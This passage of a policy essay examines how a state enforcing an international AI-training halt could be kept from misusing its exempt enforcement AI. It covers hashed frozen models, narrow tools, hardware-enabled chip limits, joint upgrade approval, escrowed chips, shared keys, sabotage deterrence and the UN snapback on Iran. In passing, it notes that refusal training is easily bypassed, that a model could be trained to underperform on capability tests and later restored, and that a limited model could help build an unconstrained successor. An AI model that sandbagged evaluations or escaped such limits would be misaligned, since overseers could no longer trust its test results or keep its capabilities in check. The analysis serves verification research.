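Chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. Suppose the enforcer keeps 20,000 H100s for its enforcement AI. At the training speed assumed earlier, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 35 hours. If the operators diverted only 5% of the chips' time, they would reach the limit in a month, and the building and its power bill would look much the same.

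Staff can also move from enforcement to forbidden work. Engineers who maintain a surveillance model correct its mistakes, add new data and make it more efficient. Some of what they learn would also help a frontier project, and the work keeps their skills current.

The model itself may be able to do forbidden research. A system that programs well enough to find weaknesses in a violator's network can probably also write and test training code. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of limits built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that AI systems already seem to speed up the discovery of better algorithms. A state with more chips could run more of these systems and improve its algorithms faster, without any large training run for inspectors to find.

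### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart. States have still managed to limit warships and long-range missiles, but they have failed to limit cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more.

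Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are found alongside many other kinds of equipment, so inspecting them worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology |
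| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with few or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons and recent drones |

Nuclear technology shows why it matters how closely a technology is integrated with a state's military. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. States accept this because nuclear sites are separate from the rest of their armed forces and reveal little about them. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention a wider military risk.

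Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that promise. Inspections might have helped, but by 1984 the US government considered them an unacceptable risk because satellites had become so important to its forces and economy.

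### Where enforcement AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect that efforts to control its military uses will face insurmountable problems. Enforcement AI also belongs there if the enforcer takes no special steps.

| Attribute | Enforcement AI without special steps | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Same chips and buildings as forbidden work | Chips that cannot train large models |
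| Development | Same methods and staff | No further training |
| Deployment | Mixed with other government computing | Separate, declared sites |
| Conversion time | Hours, by loading different software | Hardware that operators would have to replace first |
| Range of uses | One general model for many tasks | A separate tool for each task |
| Cost of another copy | Very low | Little, except a limit on chips |

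The prediction deserves some caution. Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 of 29 cases, which covered 24 technologies, but they coded the cases themselves. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which states had many other reasons not to limit. AI was not among the cases because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons.

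Inspectors enforcing a halt also have an easier task than the one Vaynman and Volpe had in mind. Because a halt bans large training runs whatever their purpose, inspectors have to distinguish training from other computing rather than military from civilian AI. They can partly do this by measuring how much work chips do and how fast they exchange data. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction applies most strongly to the enforcer's own exemption, where purpose matters again.

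Technologies can also move between zones. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. By 1971 it could tell them apart, because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos and built larger rockets for space. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, more than better satellites, removed the dual-use problem from missile talks. An enforcer could try to make a similar change on purpose by keeping its enforcement AI small, separate and visibly different from a frontier project.

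For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. Other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable if the enforcer misused its surveillance systems, but it would be far too late if the enforcer had finished a system that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

### Designs that limit what enforcement AI can do

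#### Frozen models with a published fingerprint

The enforcer could promise to use only models that existed before the halt and never to change them. To let others check, it would publish a cryptographic hash of each model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 binary digits long, called a hash. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the hash, and if the function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The hash does not reveal the weights.

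If an inspector computes the hash of the enforcer's model file years later and gets the published number, the file has not changed. This would be useful evidence, because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. But a matching hash does not prove:

- what the model can do;
- that the enforcer has no other models;
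- that its chips are running the file the inspector checked;
- that the enforcer uses the model only for enforcement.

Operators can also make a model more capable without changing it, by writing better instructions, giving it more time on each problem, or adding software that lets many copies share a task. The fingerprint should therefore cover the surrounding software, and the agreement should limit how many chips may run the model.

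Companies already use hashes to check that nobody has altered a file, but confirming that the chips are running that file is harder. Inspectors could rerun a sample of jobs on the hashed model, but Baker and colleagues treat this as an area for further research, partly because the same model can give slightly different answers each time it runs.

The two sides would also have to agree on which model to freeze. An enforcer that froze the best model available just before the halt would keep the world's most capable research assistant. A rival would prefer an older model that could still handle enforcement.

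#### Narrow tools in place of general models

A model trained only to find cooling equipment in satellite images cannot write training code. If the enforcer used a separate narrow tool for each task, a rival would have much less to fear from any of them. Some of these tools already exist, including the satellite-image classifier mentioned earlier.

Other enforcement work is hard to do with narrow AI. Reading a suspect's emails takes a broad command of language, and attacking a network takes skill at programming. The enforcer could leave some of this work to human analysts, but that would slow enforcement.

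If the enforcing state kept a general model, it might try to remove the model's dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest warn that such abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Training a model to refuse forbidden requests is unreliable because users often find ways around refusals.

Rivals would want tests to show that a tool lacked other abilities. Aarne and Petrie consider limits on measured capability technically difficult, because the tests have to work even when the developer tries to fool them. For example, the enforcer could train a model to do badly on questions about AI research and undo that training afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that even if the score is reliable, somebody still has to show that a model below the agreed score is safe enough.

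#### Facilities that cannot support large training runs

Scher and Thiergart suggest first setting aside computing that could not support a large training run, then checking that the rest isn't being used for one. The enforcer could put its enforcement AI in the first group by running it on existing chips at small sites with slow outside connections. Keeping these sites separate would also make inspections safer.

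The sites' computing power has to be small in total as well as at each site. Fifty sites with 100 H100s each could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, if their connections were fast enough or if researchers found a way to train over slow ones. The state could also truck the chips to one building. Inspectors would therefore have to check the connections and seal the equipment in place.

Keeping sites small would not prevent small experiments, and the enforcer might object that 5,000 chips are too few to monitor the whole world. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many it would need, and a rival should ask for one before agreeing to any exemption.

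#### Limits built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips called a flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that manufacturers would seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor. This processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, and could prove that the chip had kept to agreed limits without revealing everything the chip did.

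A flexHEG processor could report what the chip had done or refuse to run forbidden work. For enforcement AI, it could check a model's fingerprint before running the model and refuse to train anything. This would provide the missing assurance that the chips run only the frozen model.

Rules in a chip have limits, however. A processor can count operations, but Aarne and Petrie doubt it could determine whether a computation is dangerous. A chip that steers a drone, for instance, may not be able to detect whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. A fixed limit on computing would also become less strict as algorithms improved.

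To guard against secret flaws, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. They would also take apart about one in a thousand finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance with 100. A small compromised batch could not train a frontier model quickly, though one device might be enough to copy a model's weights.

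These chips are not ready. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set a deployment target of 2027, but Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that the technology might still need several years. Existing chips would lack the full system, so the enforcer would have to replace them or put them under other controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on simpler mechanisms in the meantime, including the limit on fast connections between groups of chips described earlier and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless it receives a new licence.

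#### Weapons that cannot strike first

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons whose own controls prevent their use for attack. His book *Engines of Creation*, as quoted in an online forum, gives the example of a space-based system that fires only when it detects a huge launch of missiles. Its owner could not use it to attack a city or blockade space.

Patell and Guest set three conditions for such a weapon to reassure an adversary:

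1. The adversary can confirm that the limits are real, that nobody can remove them, and that the owner is not building replacements without them.
2. Weapons with these limits make up a large enough share of the owner's arsenal.
3. Neither side can easily deceive the weapon about whether an attack is under way.

The last condition is especially difficult because the owner would gain from making the weapon detect an attack that had not happened, and the adversary would gain from hiding a real one. Each would also have a reason to propose trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside an agreed area, is simpler because it only requires the weapon to measure its own location.

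Active shields, which are weapons limited to self-defence, are poorly suited to enforcing a halt because an enforcer may have to disable a data centre before anyone has attacked it. A better design might work only against targets that several governments had approved, or not work in certain areas, such as a nuclear rival's missile bases. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to stop unauthorised individuals from using them, but the state itself can still open the locks.

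Drexler also expected advanced AI to help design the shields, but a halt would forbid using it. Weapons with geographic limits look feasible much sooner than weapons that can recognise aggression. Neither kind of weapon would reveal a secret programme. At most, they would limit the harm an enforcer could do with such a programme, and only until it built new weapons.

### Dangerous inventions made with permitted AI

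A model can stay within every limit on its behaviour and still help invent something that threatens a rival. Patell and Guest raise this problem for any state that promises restraint. Powerful AI would presumably speed up research in many fields, and some of the results could be weapons that work without AI. For example, an enforcer might weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent by using a permitted model to design a better missile defence, without training a new model.

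One answer is to ban permitted AI from assisting with such research. Patell and Guest warn that the ban would have to be very broad, because it is hard to know in advance which discoveries will have military uses. The ban could also rule out much useful science.

Aarne and Petrie consider a promise not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrents. States could name some of these technologies in a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. To detect inventions nobody has foreseen, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might be less impossible if AI systems on monitored chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

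Enforcement AI is easier to manage because its permitted tasks would fit on a short list. Inspectors could check a sample of its jobs against that list, and a job about missile guidance would stand out. Using narrow tools would reduce the danger further. The problem is much greater if the halt also lets the enforcer use its existing general models throughout its economy, as MIRI's draft would.

### Why the enforcer will ask for upgrades

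Frozen tools would become less effective as violators learned how they worked. A group that wanted to hide a data centre could test disguises against similar software, use smaller sites as algorithms improved, or switch to equipment that was not in the tool's training data. Suppose a detection tool finds 90% of hidden sites in its first year, and evaders learn to avoid a fifth of the remaining detections each year. The tool would find about 46% of sites after three years and 29% after five.

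If its tools were failing, an honest enforcer would ask to upgrade them. It might need new training data, engineers, a training run and perhaps more chips, which a secret programme would also need. A cheating enforcer would ask for the same things and could also say that its tools were failing.

Refusing is risky for a rival too. If enforcement weakens, some other country or company may build a dangerous system. The enforcer may also suspect that the rival refused because it has a hidden site that a better tool would find. Each side could then take the other's reasonable position as evidence of cheating.

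Many upgrades would be small enough to allow safely. MIRI's draft requires approval above 10²² FLOP, which a hundred H100s can perform in about three days. That much compute should be enough to retrain many narrow tools. The conflict is sharpest when the enforcer wants a more capable general model, because the added capability would help with research as well as enforcement.

### A joint approval procedure

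Aarne and Petrie describe a way for several states to control the rules on flexHEG chips. Every state in an agreed group has to sign each update with its own cryptographic key, or the chips will reject it. An update expires after, say, three months. If the group cannot agree on a new one, a majority can extend the old one, so a single state cannot shut down the whole system.

The enforcer and its rivals could adapt this method to enforcement AI:

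1. The enforcer shows that its present tool is failing. Neutral inspectors hide several test sites and count how many the tool finds.
2. The approvers consider other remedies first, such as more sensors or more analysts.
3. If they agree that only an upgrade will do, they set a limit on computing and list the data and methods that engineers may use.
4. A mixed team does the work at a monitored site and keeps full records.
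5. Inspectors test whether the new version finds more sites, and whether it has become better at AI research.
6. The approvers sign its fingerprint for a fixed period, and the enforcer's chips then accept it.

A majority could extend the old version's approval during a dispute. Without that provision, one rival could disable enforcement by waiting for the approval to expire.

#### If everyone is honest

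The procedure would probably work, but slowly. If each upgrade took nine months and evaders changed their methods every year, the enforcer would spend much of its time with outdated tools. Adding approvers would reassure more countries but cause further delay. In Aarne and Petrie's system, a new restriction needs every signature, so the state most willing to take risks can block it. Here the signatures would allow new capability, so the most cautious state could block an upgrade.

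#### If the enforcer is cheating

An enforcer that wanted a better research assistant could ask for one small improvement at a time. If each upgrade made the tool 10% better at AI research, ten upgrades would make it about 2.6 times as good. Inspectors should therefore compare every new version with the original, not just the previous one.

The enforcer could also use an approved project as cover and send its engineers back to a hidden laboratory with what they had learned. A mixed team would make this harder to conceal, and limiting the work to published methods would give the engineers less to take back. Neither measure would help much if the enforcer already had a capable secret team.

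#### If the rival is cheating

A rival with a hidden data centre would have a strong reason to veto a tool that might find it. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a state secretly discovers how to defeat the chips' limits and then refuses to sign the fix, so that it alone is free of the rules. They think that possibility alone might lead important states to reject binding rules on chips.

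Majority voting would prevent any single approver from blocking a request, but it could also let the enforcer approve its own requests. If the enforcer is one of five approvers, it needs only two allies. The states could require at least one vote from a group of rivals, though if there is only one major rival, this gives that rival a veto. The procedure cannot fully protect against both a cheating enforcer and a cheating rival, so its designers would have to decide which is the greater danger. A veto seems safer for upgrades that add general capability, while small repairs to narrow tools could pass by majority.

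Aarne and Petrie generally prefer agreements in which chips report violations to ones in which chips block them. Under a reporting agreement, other states can respond as soon as they discover a violation, whereas states with locked chips may need time to remove the locks.

#### If there is an emergency

The enforcer might discover a new kind of hidden site and ask for an upgrade to its AI within days. But if there were a fast route for emergencies, a cheating enforcer would exploit it first. It would be safer to let the enforcer add human analysts, inspections and aircraft at once, but require any change to a general model to go through the full procedure.

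The two sides could also prepare some upgrades before the halt by training several narrow tools, fingerprinting them, and encrypting them so that opening one would require keys from both sides. These reserves would eventually run out. A general model would be a poor choice for the reserve because it could help a state restart frontier work if someone obtained the keys.

### Successors without the limits

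Developers already use AI systems to help build the next generation. Patell and Guest point out that a state could therefore use a model with strict limits to help create a successor that has none. They call this problem succession. A promise about today's model would then offer little assurance, even if the state kept it.

One possible answer is to build a model that helps with AI development only if its successor will have the same guarantee. The successor would apply the same condition to the next model, and so on. Each step would have to be extremely reliable, because a guarantee with a 95% chance of surviving each generation would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

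Patell and Guest have doubts about the idea even if engineers could make it work. Developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and this guarantee would work by resisting such changes. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in harmful principles permanently.

Under a halt, people could control more directly how one model replaces another. There should be few new models, and the approvers could inspect each one before signing its fingerprint, so they would not have to rely on a model to check its own replacement. The simplest rule would forbid using enforcement AI for any AI development, including its own upgrades. Upgrades would take longer, but inspectors would have a clear rule to check, since any training code in a surveillance model's records would be a violation.

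That rule covers only work on monitored chips. If the enforcer copied a permitted model to a hidden site, the copy could help build a successor there without anyone's signature. The original would still match its published fingerprint, so a rival would have to find the site through the chip count, its own intelligence services or a whistleblower.

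## Giving rivals the means to punish the enforcer

A rival that finds the enforcer's hidden data centre still needs a way to respond. If one of two equally powerful states breaks an agreement, the other can stop complying too. But a rival under a halt has closed its laboratories and given up most of its chips. If it restarted frontier work in response, the enforcer would treat that as a violation and use its superior power to shut the work down, leaving the rival unable to stop the enforcer.

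The difficulty is greatest when one state enforces a halt alone, because two strong powers that lead a halt together can still hurt each other. A lone enforcer's rivals would need to secure a way to punish it before its lead became overwhelming, and most ways of doing so would require its agreement. Patell and Guest discuss several such arrangements as ways for the United States to promise restraint. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, because it would be giving up part of its sovereignty, and they are not sure that it should accept them.

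### How large a penalty has to be

The cheating formula given earlier shows what it would take to deter the enforcer. If its leaders see no risk of catastrophe, cheating does not pay when

*K* ≥ *V* × (1 − *d*) / *d*,

where *V* is the gain from a successful secret programme, *d* is the chance that others detect it in time to stop it, and *K* is the loss they then impose. With a gain of 100 and a detection chance of 0.5, the loss has to reach 100. Leaders who fear a catastrophe need less deterring. If they put the risk at 5% and count a catastrophe as ten times as bad as success is good, a loss of 45 is enough.

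The formula assumes that others can stop a programme once they detect it. They might be able to penalise a dominant enforcer but not stop its work. The enforcer would then gain 100 whether or not anyone detected the programme, and the penalty would have to reach *V*/*d*, or 200. A penalty that also disables the programme can therefore be half as large as one that only costs the enforcer money.

If the enforcer also has an even chance of escaping the penalty, by force or by trickery, the nominal penalty has to double again.

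The gain from a secret programme could be enormous. The table shows what happens as the enforcer's leaders expect a larger gain, assuming detection still stops the programme.

| Gain the leaders expect | Penalty needed if others detect 50% of programmes | Penalty needed if others detect 80% | Detection needed if the penalty stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 50% |
| 300 | 300 | 75 | 75% |
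| 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 99% |

A penalty of 100 might deter a government that expects better AI to bring a modest commercial advantage. It would do little to deter one that expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as industrialisation did. Other states can only take what the enforcer has now, and transformative AI could be worth many times more. If the enforcer's leaders valued success at ten times everything their country had to lose, other states would have to catch 91% of programmes to deter them, even if the penalty were to take everything the country had.

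A financial penalty also deters less if it comes after the enforcer has succeeded. A deposit of $500 billion is about 1.7% of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made that economy grow by 30% a year, the deposit would be worth only 0.12% of it after ten years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government willing to dominate the world seems very unlikely to hold back to avoid losing artefacts.

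### Chips in another country

In an escrow, an independent third party would hold some of the enforcer's assets, and the enforcer would forfeit them if it broke the halt. But a deposit usually has a return date, and an enforcer that meant to cheat could wait until it had its assets back.

Patell and Guest think AI chips might avoid this problem. The enforcer would house many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. Because it could keep using the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely. If inspectors reported a breach, the host could cut the power at once, then seize or destroy the chips.

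One weakness is that the deposit is worth little compared with a decisive strategic advantage. Five million H100s at $30,000 each are worth $150 billion. The enforcer would also keep some chips at home. If it sent 99% of a stock of 5 million abroad, the remaining 50,000 could still do 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 14 hours. Losing the chips abroad would make a secret programme at home more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

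Choosing a host would also be difficult. A small neutral country might give in to threats from the enforcer. A major rival could resist them, but it might study the enforcer's software, and if it seized the chips, it would gain enough computing power for a frontier programme of its own. A safer arrangement would let the host destroy the chips but not run them, which would require locks that open only with the enforcer's key.

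The two sides would also have to decide which computing work to move abroad. If the enforcer ran its enforcement AI there, the host could punish the enforcer only by switching off the system that watches every other state, and might hesitate to do so. Civilian computing would make better collateral, because companies and voters would feel the loss but the halt would continue.

An enforcer with a large lead could try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw the enforcer attack a rival, so the enforcer would have to strike both at the same time. That is harder than attacking the rival alone. But a secret programme involves no visible attack, so the enforcer could finish its new system first and use it to break into the host's controls before anyone knew of the breach.

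A more patient enforcer could let the deposit lose its value by keeping newer chips at home and leaving old ones abroad. The agreement should therefore set the share of total computing power that must stay abroad, and inspectors would have to recalculate that share every year.

### Other assets in escrow

The enforcer could also deposit shares in its companies, money or gold. These are easier to value than chips, and because they are of no use for training AI, holding them would not make the custodian a danger. But the enforcer could not use them while they were in escrow, and would want to know when it would get them back.

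Patell and Guest suggest returning the assets a fixed time after the United States reaches some threshold in AI development. Its adversaries would then have a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. Under a halt, the enforcer may not reach such a threshold and its rivals may not catch up, so the natural return date would be the end of the halt, which could be decades away. At an interest rate of 3%, $100 returned in 30 years is worth about $41 today, so even an honest enforcer would lose more than half the value of its deposit.

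The custodian could reduce this loss by paying the enforcer the income from the assets for each year it complied. Each new government would then lose income during its own term if it broke the halt, which matters because rivals doubt later governments more than the one that signed.

As with chips, the custodian has to be able to keep the assets from a much stronger state. Gold in a foreign vault is safer than a bank balance, which the enforcer's hackers might be able to change.

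### Shared keys

A shared key prevents a forbidden computation instead of punishing it afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of the chip licensing described earlier, with a regularly renewed cryptographic signature as the licence. The paper compares this to remotely disabling a stolen iPhone. The aim is to make smuggled chips useless to terrorists and small hostile states, so the chip's provider would issue the signatures.

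The same lock could give a rival some control over the enforcer. Each side would hold one of two keys, and a large computation could start only if both signed. Either side could then stop it by refusing to renew its signature.

A signature would have to expire before the chips could finish a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a 30-day signature would leave time for ten such runs. A site with 100,000 would need a new signature every few hours. Signatures that expired after a set number of operations would be more practical, if the chips could count operations reliably.

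The rival could abuse its key by refusing to sign, either to disable enforcement or to win an unrelated concession, much as it could abuse a veto over upgrades. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require separate authorisation to connect to more chips or to switch from running models to training them. If the rival's key controlled only these changes, the rival could block a large training run but could not shut down a surveillance model that both sides had already approved.

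Shared keys work only on chips that have the lock. An enforcer with a large lead could hide older chips, have its factories make some without locks, or find a way to break the locks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such features are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security. A smuggler has a few stolen chips and limited skill, but the enforcing state may be home to the companies that designed the chips. The keys would therefore be most useful for declared data centres, where inspectors could also check that nobody had replaced the chips.

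### Data centres left open to sabotage

Rivals could also keep the ability to damage the enforcer's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers are already in this position with each other. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, either by succeeding or by losing control of its system, so they would sabotage the project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

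Sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn how far its project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the damage may look like an accident.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power supply.
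5. The rival attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The rival needs no court or host country, because it decides for itself when to act. It also needs less cooperation from the enforcer than under any other arrangement, though the enforcer can help by not protecting its data centres too well. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 limits on missile defences, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other. They recommend a similar understanding not to fortify data centres, and want governments to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

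They doubt that fortification would work in any case. Building a very large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still damage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage as an alternative to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect states to break unless a threat of force backs it. A rival's ability to sabotage could provide that threat under a halt, but it would work less well than in an open race.

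A rival can only sabotage what it can find. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the public evidence supports this only for sites with about 10,000 chips or more. Their argument against building underground is also about the world's largest supercomputers, but a secret programme could be much smaller.

The enforcer can also retaliate, so a weaker state that fired missiles at its data centre would risk a war it expected to lose. A threat of covert cyberattacks is more believable, though such attacks may become harder if the enforcer uses its best models to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks. A rival with nuclear weapons is in a stronger position, because the enforcer would have to fear that retaliating could lead to nuclear war.

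Weak defences would also leave enforcement AI open to attack by anyone with a hidden project to protect. If the enforcer kept its detection systems in a few small buildings, as described earlier, it could fortify those buildings and leave its large stocks of chips vulnerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues also don't intend the standoff to last for decades, as a halt might. Over that time, a rival would have to find more and smaller targets as algorithms improved.

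### Automatic penalties

Each of these arrangements depends on someone deciding to act against a stronger state. Patell and Guest consider a way to avoid this, which they call automatic degradation. If there were credible evidence that the United States had launched a first strike, some of its important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or parts of the financial system, would lock or begin to degrade. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres.

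They suggest a manual version of this switch may already exist. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

It is much easier to design a trigger for a first strike than for a breach of the halt. Missiles and large cyberattacks have immediate effects, while a training run in a closed building may have none that outsiders can see. A trigger for a breach would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a broken seal on a store of chips, a meter reading above the power use the enforcer declared, or a formal finding by inspectors. The enforcer could avoid setting off most of these triggers by training AI at a site without sensors.

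The enforcer could also build new systems without connecting them to the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that evidence of this could trigger the penalty too, but they regard that idea as much more speculative. They add that replacing the connected systems would be expensive, which gives the enforcer some reason not to try.

#### False alarms

Even an honest enforcer has good reason to fear an automatic penalty, because a false alarm could trigger it. If 200 sites each sent one report a week, and one report in 10,000 was a false positive, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-positive rate of no more than about one in a million reports.

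If an honest enforcer has a 1% chance each year of being wrongly punished, its chance over 20 years is about 18%. With a penalty of 100, its expected loss is 18, which it might accept if it valued a lasting halt at 30, as in an earlier example. At 5% a year, the chance over 20 years is 64% and the expected loss is 64, so the enforcer would refuse.

Designers could require two sensors to agree before a penalty applied. If the sensors' errors were independent, this would protect the enforcer from almost all false alarms, but more real violations would go unpunished. If each sensor detected half of all violations, only a quarter would be detected by both, and the penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 would rise from 100 to 300.

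#### Forged evidence

A rival could also set off the penalty on purpose with forged evidence, since it would gain a great deal from crippling the enforcer. Any country or company with a hidden AI project would gain too, because the penalty might disable the systems looking for that project. The more damaging the penalty, the more these parties would spend on forgery.

Patell and Guest compare the problem to one with active shields, the weapons described earlier that fire only in response to an attack. An adversary could disable a shield by hiding the signs of an attack, perhaps by jamming a signal, but to trigger an automatic penalty it would have to create a false signal. Faking one should be harder if each sensor signs its reports with a cryptographic key. However, with some physical sensors, it is easier to cause a false reading than to prevent them from detecting a real event.

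A milder penalty would limit the damage from a mistake. Patell and Guest note that the parties could choose how long the penalty lasted and how quickly it wore off. A month-long power cut would be much easier to accept than the destruction of a data centre, but it would deter less.

The parties could instead allow a council or court to cancel the penalty before it took effect. Patell and Guest are unsure whether this is wise. A dominant state might pressure the council or court into cancelling a deserved penalty, but if nobody could cancel one, a single false alarm might be disastrous.

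### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest cite the UN sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, suspended the sanctions as part of the JCPOA, the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution also included a "snapback" to restore them if Iran broke its commitments.

Under the procedure described in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, any participant in the Iran nuclear agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief.

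This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members can block new sanctions. Under the snapback, any permanent member could restore the old sanctions by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief, and no other member could use its veto to stop them.

#### How the procedure worked in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process for restoring the sanctions in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep them suspended. Four of its 15 members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later, a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same margin, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

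In this narrow sense the penalty worked. Russia and China both opposed it, and neither could prevent it from taking legal effect.

#### The dispute over its validity

Russia and China deny that the snapback happened. Another UN account, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, records the main arguments from the September debate. Britain said the procedure required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran had seriously failed to comply. Russia replied that the three European countries had themselves repeatedly violated the agreement. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the agreement in 2018. Iran said it had not broken the agreement, but France pointed to inspectors' reports that Iran had exceeded every limit.

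The dispute has since kept the Council from monitoring the sanctions. By September 2026, the committee responsible for them still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Diplomats said that Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September, the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. They maintain that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Britain insists that they still bind every UN member.

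France has said it will look at how to enforce the sanctions. According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), one possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one formed after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

#### Whether the threat deterred Iran

The threat of the snapback did not keep Iran within the agreement's limits. France dates Iran's breaches to 2019, six years before anyone used the procedure. China argues that American pressure had already deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits. If so, the threat of renewed UN sanctions was weak because Iran had less left to lose. An enforcer would likewise have little reason to fear losing a benefit it no longer received.

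Reimposing the sanctions has not restored Iran's compliance either. NDTV reports that inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks and the later war make it impossible to tell how much the sanctions achieved by themselves.

#### What a halt could do differently

Iran is much weaker than the states that punished it, but an enforcer might be the strongest state in the world, with a Security Council veto and allies that depend on it. It could also copy Russia's argument and say that its accuser had lost the right to complain by breaking the halt first. Since an anxious rival has reason to hide some AI work, the charge might be true. The agreement should therefore state in advance who can trigger a penalty, and whether a state that has broken the halt itself loses that right.

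The right to trigger the penalty should last at least as long as the halt, or the enforcer could wait for that right to lapse. The procedure would also need to take much less than 30 days, because in that time a site with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP about a hundred times.

The snapback restored a legal duty, but governments that rejected the decision could refuse to carry it out. Refusal would be less of a problem if the enforcer's chips were in another country, because the host could cut their power without waiting for any other government to act.

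## Laws, treaties and international bodies that bind the enforcer

A country that holds the enforcer's chips can cut their power at any time, but it also needs to know when it has the right to. If it acts on suspicion alone, the enforcer can treat the cut as an attack. Laws and treaties can settle in advance:

- who can order an inspection of the enforcer;
- who judges the result;
- who can punish the enforcer;
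- who can veto any of these steps.

| Arrangement | Who orders an inspection | Who judges | Who punishes | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary openness | The enforcer, by inviting visitors | Each foreign government for itself | Nobody has an agreed right to | The enforcer |
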